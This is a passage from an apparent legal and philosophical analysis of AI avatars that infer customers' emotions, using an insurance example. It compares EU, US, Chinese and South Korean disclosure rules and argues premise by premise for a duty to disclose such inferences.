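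In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) criticizes rules of this kind with the example of an employer who receives a score describing an applicant as emotionally unstable. The score and the employer's decision may be the same whether the data came from a brain sensor or from old online posts, but the applicant's legal protection may differ. Horiuchi would apply a common rule, regardless of the data's source, whenever technology produces a conclusion about an identifiable person's mental state and someone treats it as evidence. Invasive sensors could bring extra duties.

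Horiuchi is also wary of broadening the law by calling all such outputs "mental data," because that would make fallible guesses sound like facts about the mind. The proposal avoids this by regulating the claim that a person is frustrated without treating it as true. It would cover both of the insurer's programs and bring many more companies under the law, including some that only analyze complaint emails.

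### A model that reads tone without being sold for it

The Act defines an emotion recognition system by its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The insurer might buy a general speech model that responds to tone of voice but that its provider never describes as recognizing emotions. On a literal reading, that model isn't an emotion recognition system, so the insurer doesn't have to give notice of one.

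The general part of the European Commission's draft closes some of this gap. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding emotion recognition in the terms of service won't help a provider whose marketing promotes it. A company that advertises how well its voice model detects frustration would have difficulty denying that emotion recognition is an intended use.

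The insurer can also set the system's purpose itself. If it instructs the model to slow down whenever a customer sounds upset, it is using the model to infer emotions. If a company changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. The digital-rights group CDT Europe has asked the Commission to clarify when this happens, according to CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. Splitting the work between suppliers doesn't avoid the rule, because the draft treats components with a combined purpose as one system. A perception model from one company and a language model from another would therefore count together.

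The remaining case is a model that speaks more softly to unhappy customers although nobody has advertised it as doing so or instructed it to. The draft distinguishes between detecting a whisper and using the whisper to infer an emotion. A model that lowers its volume when a customer whispers may be matching her volume, or it may have inferred distress. She would hear the same quiet reply in both cases. Testing the model with the same words in different tones would show whether tone affects the reply, but not whether the model inferred an emotion from it.

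The Commission's draft would probably cover many general voice models whose makers know the models respond to mood. But those makers have a reasonable defense under the Act's wording, because responding to tone isn't obviously the purpose of a general model. Under Horiuchi's proposal, a system's actual use could determine whether the rule applies. The provider couldn't avoid the rule by labeling the system differently, but the technical ability to infer emotions wouldn't be enough to trigger it.

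### Duties that begin in December 2027

Emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation, allow automatic logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties could do more than a notice to help an auditor find out what an avatar inferred and how often it was wrong.

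The Act exempts some high-risk systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behavior. An avatar that estimates a customer's mood to adapt its reply is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

The high-risk duties for emotion recognition were due to apply from August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI has delayed them until December 2, 2027. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first of the harmonized standards appeared only in October 2026.

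In its July guidelines, the European Commission describes the requirement to tell people about emotion recognition as one safeguard that should work alongside the high-risk rules. That requirement took effect on schedule, but the high-risk rules were delayed. For 16 months, an insurer has to tell its customers that software is inferring their emotions, but the software doesn't have to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirements.

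Some avatars may escape the high-risk rules for longer, because systems on the market before a cutoff date generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly. An avatar whose developer keeps replacing the underlying model might lose this exemption quickly.

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will come closer to level 5. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The customer might be able to demand an explanation if the insurer used an inference of hostility to reject her claim, but not merely because the avatar had spoken more gently.

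### What the Act bans

Some uses are illegal even when disclosed. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* gives examples of banned systems from the Commission's guidance, including those that monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams through voice and video. The ban also covers recruitment and probation.

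The insurer may therefore analyze a customer's voice for frustration after notifying her, but it may not do the same to the employee who takes over the call. A recording contains both voices, so the software would have to separate them. The ban could also affect training avatars. A new claims adjuster may practice with an avatar that plays an angry customer, but the employer would risk violating the ban if the avatar scored the adjuster's own emotions and passed the results to a manager.

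Another ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). To fall under the ban, a technique must also materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. As artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, that ban depends on a system's objective or effect, not the purpose its provider declared, so a company can break it without meaning to.

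An avatar that detected a customer's money worries and used them to push through a ruinously low settlement might violate both bans. But the ordinary version of the insurance call probably violates neither. The avatar gives a true explanation at a moment when the customer is likely to accept it, and she may lose a few hundred euros by not disputing the payout. It would be hard to prove that the timing impaired her decision or that the loss was significant harm, particularly if she never learned what the software had inferred. (Whether more bans would protect her better than notices is a separate question.)

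### What a privacy notice has to add

The GDPR requires companies to disclose some of the information that the AI Act leaves out. A company that collects personal data directly from someone must tell them its purposes, its legal basis, how long it will keep the data and who will receive it. The insurer therefore has to say why it analyzes the customer's voice. "To improve our service" would be a weak answer, because the purposes must be specific. If the insurer also uses the analysis to reduce disputes over payouts, it has to disclose that too.

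This comes closer than any of the five levels to disclosing motive. But such information is usually in a long privacy notice, which customers are unlikely to read before discussing a claim.

A Hungarian case shows what can happen when the notice leaves out emotion analysis. Budapest Bank recorded its customer-service calls, and each night software used keywords and the sound of the speech to estimate callers' emotions. The software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied, and employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back.

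A bank told callers that it was recording them, but not that software was analyzing their voices for emotion. Callers had no effective way to object. The bank's own assessment had concluded that the analysis posed a high risk to them, but the bank had mostly not put the safeguards it listed into practice. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €700,000 at the time, and ordered it to make the practice comply with the GDPR.

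The bank had claimed that its legitimate interests justified the analysis, but the authority found that it had not properly weighed those interests against its customers' rights, so a better notice alone would not have made the analysis lawful. The case is a useful precedent for the insurance avatar, since a dissatisfied caller on the phone is in much the same position as a frustrated one on video. The avatar arguably goes further, because it acts on its guess during the call, whereas the bank used its guesses to have a person call back and ask what was wrong.

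### Asking for the inference

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them, usually within a month. The customer could use it to ask whether the insurer's file describes her as frustrated. The answer would be a level 4 disclosure, but it would arrive after the call.

The right applies only if the inference counts as personal data. In the leading case, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. Personal data can include opinions, and information can "relate to" a person through its content, purpose or effect. A software conclusion that a named customer is frustrated seems to fit this definition easily, even if it is wrong.

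Correcting the inference may be harder than obtaining it. In *Nowak*, the Court said that the right to correct data doesn't let a candidate fix wrong answers after the exam. It also suggested that an examiner's comment would be inaccurate if it didn't record what the examiner thought. An insurer could argue by analogy that "frustrated" is an accurate record of what its software concluded, whatever the customer felt. That would be a poor result for her, because the label also describes her, and she has the best evidence of whether it is true. She could at least ask the insurer to add her account to the file.

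The avatar may also use a note about her mood for one reply and then delete it, which leaves the insurer with no record to hand over. According to the GDPR's preamble, companies should not keep personal data solely to be able to answer possible requests. This protects people from large archives of their supposed moods, but it also makes the shortest-lived inferences the hardest to examine. If an inference exists only among a speech model's internal numbers, the insurer may not know how to find it even during the call.

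### Sensitive inferences

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain data, including data about health, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific justification to process them. The protected categories do not include emotions, and they include biometric data only when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely. An avatar can estimate a user's mood without identifying the user.

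Ordinary data can fall into a protected category because of what can be inferred from them. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish declarations of interests, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't on the list of sensitive data, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that data which reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction, deserve the same protection as data that reveal it directly.

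If the insurance avatar concludes that a flat voice suggests depression, the insurer is probably processing health data. A conclusion that the speaker is frustrated is less likely to count. The law is harder to apply when the software could draw a sensitive conclusion but doesn't. In the Lithuanian case, the rule applied whether or not readers actually made the deduction. Applied without limit, that rule would make almost every video call sensitive, because a face can suggest a person's ethnic origin and a cough can suggest an illness. Courts will need to limit it, for example by asking whether the company intends to draw the conclusion or is reasonably likely to.

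### When an inference leads to a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency reached its result. The Court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, in a form an ordinary person can understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. Telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result might help. If the agency wants to protect trade secrets, it must give the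 disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

This is the strongest support in EU law for level 5. Explaining how different data would have changed the result is much like comparing the replies the avatar generates with and without the note about the customer's mood. Under the judgment, companies also can't simply answer that their methods are confidential.

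But the right to an explanation applies only to significant automated decisions. If software used the customer's apparent frustration to decide whether she got a better offer, she might be entitled to an explanation. If it only chose a warmer voice, she almost certainly wouldn't be. The insurer could have an employee approve each settlement and argue that the decision wasn't solely automated, but that argument would be weak if the employee accepted whatever the software recommended.

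The Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the high-risk duties, did not remove these rights. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law expands the legal basis under the GDPR for some data processing used to detect bias. That could help an insurer check whether its avatar misreads some groups of customers more often than others.

A separate proposal that the Commission published in November 2025 would change the GDPR more directly. One of its changes would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a patient could get a free first copy of their dental records even though they wanted it to bring a claim against the dentist. The proposed change could give the insurer grounds to resist a similar request from a customer who wants her inferred mood as evidence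 in a dispute over her payout.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that existing rights do too little about inferences. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have less control over what companies conclude about them than over the data they provide, although the conclusions may affect them more. They also point out that the Court of Justice has been reluctant to let people use data protection law to challenge the assessments themselves.

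The proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterward.

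The insurer using the avatar would find the first two explanations awkward, because it would have to say why a dropped gaze should affect how it treats a claim. The third could be very difficult, because the insurer would have to show that its software can recognize frustration in people like this customer, and scientists disagree about how well faces reveal feelings.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would make a company defend its guesses, which the five levels don't require. A company could disclose all five truthfully while relying on a guess that is usually wrong. One drawback is that the proposal covers only high-risk inferences. A mood estimate that only softens the avatar's voice probably wouldn't count, even if thousands of such adjustments lowered the number of disputed payouts. A note in the file that described the customer as hostile and affected her next claim would be much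 more likely to count.

No EU law grants this right in full. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover part of it from December 2027 by requiring providers to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Those instructions go to the insurer, which has no general duty under the Act to pass the figures on to its customers.

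## What the law requires in the United States and Asia

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so what the insurance customer can find out depends largely on her state. A California privacy law gives people the clearest route to level 4, although it doesn't mention emotion recognition.

### California's right to see inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people request the specific pieces of personal information a business has collected about them. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022) explains, personal information includes inferences that a business draws from other information listed in the law "to create a profile about a consumer." The profile can reflect someone's psychological trends, behavior or attitudes, so a note that a customer is easily frustrated fits that description.

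The California Consumer Privacy Act left it unclear whether a business has "collected" an inference that it drew itself. A state legislator asked the Attorney General, whose office answered in March 2022 that people have a right to know such inferences. The right applies whether the business generated the inference or bought it, according to Crowell & Moring's *California AG Interprets “Inferences” Under CCPA* (2022). It also covers inferences drawn from public information that the Act otherwise exempts, as the National Law Review notes.

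Morrison Foerster (2022) notes that the Attorney General set a two-part test. The inference must come from a kind of information that the Act lists, and the business must use the inference to create a profile. An avatar's inference should easily pass the first part, whether or not the measurements could identify the customer, because the Act lists audio and visual information separately from biometric information.

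The second part is harder. The Attorney General gave the example of a business that infers a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a package, but doesn't build a profile. A company could argue that it isn't building a profile either if it uses a guess to soften one reply and then discards it. But the opinion contrasts the delivery with inferences that businesses use to predict, target or affect what consumers do, and timing an explanation so that a customer accepts a payout looks a lot like affecting what she does. The company's argument is much weaker if it saves "frustrated" in her file.

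The main limit is trade secrets, which the Act doesn't require a business to reveal. IAPP's *California attorney general offers CCPA opinion on data inferences* (2022) reports that a business that withholds an inference on this ground must prove that the inference is a trade secret. The Attorney General also distinguished the algorithm, which may be secret, from its conclusions about an individual, which the business must disclose. So a customer could learn that the software labeled her frustrated (level 4), but not how it reached that conclusion or what the avatar did with it (level 5).

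The opinion still appears sound. It does not bind courts, though they tend to give such opinions weight. Amendments that took effect in 2023 kept the wording on inferences and added a right to correct inaccurate information. *California Legislative Session Roundup* (Williams, 2024) covers two later changes. One of them, AB 1008, made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. In principle, that should help when an inference exists only inside a speech model.

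A business normally has 45 days to answer such a request, so the disclosure can come weeks after the call. The CCPA exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that applies to insurers. The insurer could therefore probably refuse much of this customer's request, while an online shop using the same avatar could not refuse on that ground.

People who don't make a request learn very little. A business must tell them what categories of information it collects, and "inferences" can be one of those categories. From January 2027, state regulations will also require businesses to explain, on request, how they used automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. That requirement won't apply when an avatar just speaks more gently to someone, because that isn't a significant decision.

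### Why biometric laws often miss the guess

Illinois has the country's best-known biometric law, which requires a company to tell people in writing what biometric data it will collect, why, and for how long, and to get a written release before collecting it. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. If this law applied to the avatar, it would require level 2 disclosure and consent.

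But the law protects fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand, or face, along with information based on them that companies use to identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who didn't use Facebook sued because the company had analyzed his face in photos his friends uploaded. Facebook had turned each face into a string of numbers, which it compared with stored templates of its users. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the numbers couldn't identify someone who wasn't a user.

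Most of what an avatar measures is further still from identification. A score for a raised mouth corner describes an expression that millions of people could make. If the insurer made a voiceprint to check that the caller was really its customer, the voiceprint would be the kind of data the law protects, but the measurement of her flat tone a minute later probably wouldn't be. (This insurer would escape either way, because the Illinois law exempts financial institutions covered by Gramm-Leach-Bliley.)

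Some cases are open to argument. A face tracker scans the geometry of a face, and a company that stores the scan with a customer's name might be able to use it to identify her later, even if it only wanted to know whether she was smiling. A court could focus on how the company uses the data or on how it could use it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's September 2026 analysis, *It's Just Math*, describes how unsettled the definition of biometric data is. Illinois, Texas and Washington have separate biometric laws, and more than 20 states give biometric data extra protection in their general privacy laws. Legislators across the country are considering a new exemption, which has revived the dispute over what counts. The result will affect face scans that could identify someone but that a company uses only to track expressions. However, if identification remains part of the definition, a company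 could still infer frustration from signals that don't identify anyone, and these laws would not require it to disclose that.

Some narrower laws regulate the inference itself. California's penal code prohibits using a system that examines someone's voiceprint or voice stress patterns to determine whether they are telling the truth, unless they consent in writing beforehand. An insurer may therefore need a customer's written consent before its avatar listens for signs of a fraudulent claim, but it would not need that consent to listen for frustration.

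Another Illinois law requires employers that use AI to analyze video job interviews to notify applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate them, and obtain their consent. That covers levels 2 and 3, so legislators can evidently require this much disclosure, though they have not done so for people making insurance claims.

### California's ban on emotion recognition at work

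California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on September 30, 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) lists it as Chapter 853 of that year's statutes. The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes an exception for tools used "to ensure safety." The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California statutes.

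California's ban defines surveillance tools to include systems that collect employees' communications, as Santiago (2026) explains in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*. It therefore seems to cover software that guesses an employee's mood from emails, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data. The EU's workplace ban applies only to biometric data.

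Legislators narrowed the bill in other respects. An earlier version also banned inferences from the way a person walks, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that employers worried broad wording would cover ordinary security cameras and systems that detect tired truck drivers. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, which is small for a large employer unless a court counts each employee or recording as a separate violation.

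The safety exception could be too broad, because an employer could present nearly any emotion detector as a safety measure, for example by saying that it looks for angry workers to prevent violence.

The experience of Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, shows why workers wanted the ban. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that she has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy. The new law may not cover such a score, though, because an employer could say that it measures how caring she sounds to patients, not what she feels.

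AB 1883 bans a practice instead of requiring notice of it. A separate proposal to make employers disclose when they use AI at work failed in an Assembly committee earlier in 2026, though the unions plan to revive it, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws* (2026). AB 1883 gives the insurance customer neither a ban nor a right to notice. If the avatar transfers her call to a human adjuster in California, the law prohibits the insurer from using AI to monitor the adjuster's mood but not the customer's.

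The ban on collecting neural data won't help her either. HR Dive notes that the definition excludes anything inferred from nonneural information, so a guess based on a face doesn't count. Most state laws on neural data add it to an existing list of sensitive data, which Solove (2026) considers insufficient in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*. Horiuchi's objection to rules that depend on the data's source also applies here, because California would treat a headband reading as sensitive, but the insurer can reach the same conclusion through her webcam.

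### What US chatbot laws require

Another new California law, AB 1609, applies more directly to the insurance avatar. Companies must disclose that a customer service agent is a chatbot. When someone asks for a human, a large company must also genuinely try to provide one within 15 minutes, or else book a time to talk, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* that the law starts on January 1, 2027, and covers phone and digital services from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

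The disclosure is only level 1. The right to a human may help the customer more, since it lets her leave a conversation she distrusts without proving anything about the software. But she has to ask for a human, and she has less reason to do so if nobody has told her that the avatar is analyzing her face.

California and New York have specific rules for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice that the companion is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. New York requires notice that the companion is AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, for adults as well as minors.

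In September 2026, Newsom signed amendments that require operators of AI companions to assess risks to children, verify ages and submit to independent child safety audits, as Tobey and colleagues explain. The audits could produce better information than a notice, but they needn't examine what a companion infers about an adult's mood.

These laws can require companies to make inferences. Under SB 243, an operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts for its annual reports. The operator has to publish the protocol on its website, so users can learn roughly how the companion will respond (a general form of level 5). It doesn't have to tell a particular user that the system has classified them as at risk. Operators have good reasons to be careful about how they say that to someone in distress, but a user who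 has been wrongly classified may never find out.

### China's rules on humanlike services

China has gone further in requiring software to assess how people feel. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, sound or video. The details here come from the draft, and binding rules may be worded differently. A companion avatar clearly fits this description. An insurance avatar that warms its voice to calm a customer might also fit, depending on how much emotional interaction the measures require.

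The draft requires providers to be able to recognize users' states and assess their emotions and dependence on the service, while protecting their privacy. If a user shows extreme emotions or signs of addiction, the provider must intervene. If a user explicitly mentions suicide, a human must take over the conversation.

The provider must tell users prominently that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up when they first use the service, when they log in again, and when it detects excessive dependence. After two hours of continuous use, it must show another pop-up suggesting a break. A pop-up triggered by apparent dependence could in theory reveal a level 4 inference, but users see similar reminders when they log in, so they can't easily tell that the software has inferred something about them.

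The draft protects "user interaction data," which would include an emotional conversation, but it has no separate category for emotional data. Providers generally need a user's consent to share this data with others and separate consent to train models on it, and they must let users delete it. Children need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. None of these rules lets an adult choose whether the software assesses their emotions during the conversation. Providers have to make that assessment, so they could hardly let users refuse it.

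Providers also may not manipulate users emotionally or set "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. This ban addresses the worry about the insurance payout more directly than a notice does, though a regulator would still have to show that a well-timed, truthful explanation was a trap.

China's general privacy law also gives people the right to see the personal information a company holds about them and to have the company explain automated decisions that have a major effect on them. As in Europe, these rights help most with inferences the company has saved.

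### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that offer products or services based on generative AI, or on what the law calls high-impact AI, must tell users in advance that AI is involved. They must also clearly label artificial sounds, images and video that are hard to distinguish from real ones, so a lifelike avatar could need both the notice and the label. The maximum fine for failing to give the advance notice is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

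The Act has no rule on emotion recognition and doesn't require consent for it. Operators of high-impact AI, which covers areas such as healthcare, hiring and loan assessments, must be able to explain the main criteria behind a result as far as technically possible. An avatar that helped decide whether to pay a claim might qualify as high-impact if the decision significantly affected the customer's rights.

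The Act leaves most rules on data and consent to Korea's privacy law. That law treats data about a person's body or behavior as sensitive if a company processes it to identify them, so it has much the same gap as the Illinois law. It also lets people access their personal information and ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

### The five levels compared

The table shows what companies must disclose about an avatar that infers emotions. "General notice" means a privacy notice about data collection that might not mention emotions. In every jurisdiction where customers can get level 4 disclosure, they have to ask for it.

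| Jurisdiction | 1: It is an AI | 2: It senses the user | 3: Kinds of inference | 4: The current inference | 5: Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, for emotion recognition | Partly | On request, if kept | Only for significant decisions |
| California | Yes, for customer service and many companions | General notice | General notice | On request, if part of a profile | Only for significant decisions, from 2027 |
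| Illinois (biometric and video-interview laws) | No | If the data can identify the person, or in job interviews | Only in job interviews | No | No |
| China (2025 draft and privacy law) | Yes, repeatedly | General notice | General notice | On request, if kept | Only for major decisions |
| South Korea | Yes | General notice | General notice | On request, if kept | Only for high-impact AI or fully automated decisions |

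## The argument for a duty to disclose, premise by premise

None of these laws makes an insurer volunteer what its avatar has concluded about a customer. It may still owe her that for moral reasons. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The avatar forms conclusions about a person that the person did not volunteer and cannot observe.
2. It uses them to shape what it says, sometimes for its operator's benefit.
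3. People cannot guard their interests against an influence they cannot identify.
4. Disclosure would give them that ability at an acceptable cost.

Therefore the operator owes the person disclosure.

Companies don't owe people everything that would help them, so the argument needs another premise: anyone who exposes others to a risk for their own benefit should give them the means to avoid harm when that is easy to do. For example, a shop with a wet floor should put out a sign. The shop could instead dry the floor, just as the insurer could turn off the sensing. So the duty to disclose applies only if the insurer reads its customers' faces and voices.

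### Premise 1: Conclusions the person did not volunteer

The customer can tell whether she is frustrated, but she can't observe whether the avatar has concluded that she is. She can't observe what a human claims handler concludes either. People reveal feelings in every conversation, and others infer those feelings with no duty to say so.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends a general version of this objection, arguing that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, not realizing that this means his kidneys are failing. Tom infers that they are, and it is hard to say where he went wrong, because every step was innocent. By the same reasoning, a customer who joins a video call has shown the insurer her face, and the insurer may infer anything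 from it.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the opposite view, because they think people can't give up a right by accident. They imagine an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher who works this out and tells the newspapers wrongs her, even though she published the data herself. They argue that the right to privacy gives people reasonable control over how they present themselves. It therefore covers inferences people didn't mean to make possible, provided others have reason to think they would want those inferences kept private. The insurance customer who says "that's fine" is presenting herself as content, so the right could well cover the inference that she is frustrated.

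Rumbold and Wilson accept an awkward consequence of this view. If Sherlock Holmes met the actress at a party and deduced her illness from her stories, the deduction alone would infringe her privacy. Mainz adds that a man who can tell how people vote from the trucks they drive might have to avoid hearing his neighbor describe a new one. But Rumbold and Wilson excuse conclusions that people can't help drawing, such as realizing from a friend's bad coq au vin that the friend didn't spend the summer training as a chef. That excuse covers the human claims handler, who can't help hearing a flat voice, but not the insurer, which bought a perception model and connected it to the call.

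Even Mainz's principle, the view most permissive of inference, gives the insurer a reason to make a level 2 disclosure before the call. The principle applies only to information obtained legitimately, and Mainz suggests in a note that some requests for information may amount to deception, such as asking for facts in order to draw a conclusion that the other person doesn't foresee and wouldn't want drawn. An insurer comes close to this when it asks a customer to turn on her camera "so we can talk face to face" but also wants to read her mood.

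A duty to disclose can't rest on privacy alone, because neither account deals well with the conclusions that might hurt her most. Mainz assumes that the inference is correct and finds it strange to call a false belief about someone a violation of their privacy, but an avatar's conclusions are often false. Rumbold and Wilson exempt judgments of character, because it is for other people to decide whether someone is modest or wise. Her right to privacy might therefore cover "she is frustrated" but not "she is a difficult customer", although the second note could do more damage in her file.

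### What changes when software does the reading

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a more detailed way to compare the avatar with the handler. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five features, and changing any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The table applies these features to the insurance call.

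| | Human claims handler | Sensing avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The customer | The customer |
| Who sends it | The customer, through her face and voice | The same |
| Who receives it | The handler | The insurer, and perhaps its software supplier |
| Type of information | An impression of her mood | A written label or description, and possibly the recording |
| Condition on the flow | Each can read the other, and the impression mostly fades | Only the customer is readable, and the insurer can keep the result |

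The last row matters most. Nissenbaum points out that when a camera replaces a passerby, people lose reciprocity because they can no longer see who sees them. An avatar hides this loss by giving the customer a face to look at. She can learn nothing about the insurer by studying that face, whereas a human handler might reveal a bluff by blushing.

Recording also lets an observer learn more by combining observations. Ten people who each glance into a shopper's cart on ten different days learn much less than one party who records every visit. An insurer can learn even more because it can compare customers. A claims handler learns over the years that a warm explanation settles people who have gone quiet. An insurer could try ten explanations on 100,000 callers and find out which works best on people with a flat voice and a lowered gaze. It would then use what it learned from all those calls to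 negotiate with a customer who has probably made very few insurance claims.

Some sensors also measure things that no handler could, such as the heart rates and pupil widths in the study by Wei and colleagues. But a webcam captures little that an attentive person across a table wouldn't notice, so an avatar that uses only a webcam differs from the handler mainly in memory, scale and reciprocity.

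Nissenbaum also denies that the rules for raw data apply to what a company infers from it. Shoppers accept that a store knows what they bought, but many were shocked to learn that the retailer Target had used purchases to work out who was pregnant. If anything, she argues, the sensitivity of the conclusion should restrict what companies do with the raw data. On this view, someone who agrees to a video call hasn't agreed to have their mood inferred, and an insurer can't rely on the camera light as notice that it is doing so.

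A changed flow isn't automatically wrong. Nissenbaum would next ask whose interests it serves, which wider values it affects, and whether it advances the purposes of the setting. People can disagree about all three, and Diamantis attacks this weakness in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. A judge who applied the theory to a new technology would have to choose a familiar setting to compare it with. The insurer would propose a sympathetic claims handler, and the customer might propose a lie detector. Diamantis expects companies to win these disputes over time, because they have better lawyers and appear in court more often.

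That is a good reason not to make contextual integrity the legal test, but the comparison still stands. The first premise holds because the avatar's reading differs from a handler's in ways the customer has no reason to expect. It doesn't depend on her not having volunteered her feelings, since people often don't.

### Premise 2: Influence for the operator's benefit

Many adaptations help the person. An avatar that slows down for a confused customer, or waits for an upset person to calm down, does what a considerate human would. The premise is qualified with "sometimes," so these cases don't refute it, but they raise the possibility that an operator with good motives owes no disclosure.

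Good motives may not be enough to make undisclosed monitoring acceptable. In 2014 the British and Irish charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that searched public Twitter posts for signs of distress. Anyone could sign up, and Radar would then monitor everyone they followed and alert them if someone seemed to be struggling. As Rumbold and Wilson recount, the charity neither told the people it monitored nor asked their consent, reasoning that their posts were public. A petition accused it of collecting and sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and Samaritans shut Radar down permanently nine days after the launch. People objected even though the charity had nothing to sell, partly because the alerts went to followers they might never have told about their distress.

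A defender of the insurer could also say that an avatar has to speak in some tone, so it can't be wrong to choose one that suits the listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar defense of "nudges," small changes in how someone presents a choice that make one option more likely, with an example. A man on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, an avatar can't avoid influencing the listener in some way, but the company is still responsible for the influence it chooses.

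A company's motives are usually mixed, and one conversation won't reveal them. Suppose an insurer's avatar explains things again when a customer seems about to dispute a payout, but not when she seems confused about a benefit she hasn't claimed. Each explanation is helpful by itself. The pattern across calls shows that the insurer uses the avatar's inferences to protect its money, but only the insurer can see that pattern. If good intentions removed the duty to disclose, each company would decide for itself whether it had that duty.

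So the second premise supports a duty to disclose that gets stronger as the operator's interests conflict more with the customer's. The duty is weak when the avatar slows down for someone who is hard of hearing, and strong when the operator gains at the customer's expense.

### Premise 3: Influence that people cannot identify

The fullest defense of this premise comes from the account of manipulation in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019). In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late. She can persuade them, by arguing that summer shoppers stay out longer or by offering overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and make up their own minds, even if coercion leaves them only one acceptable choice. Manipulation, which Susser and colleagues define as hidden influence, instead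 steers a person's decision without their awareness.

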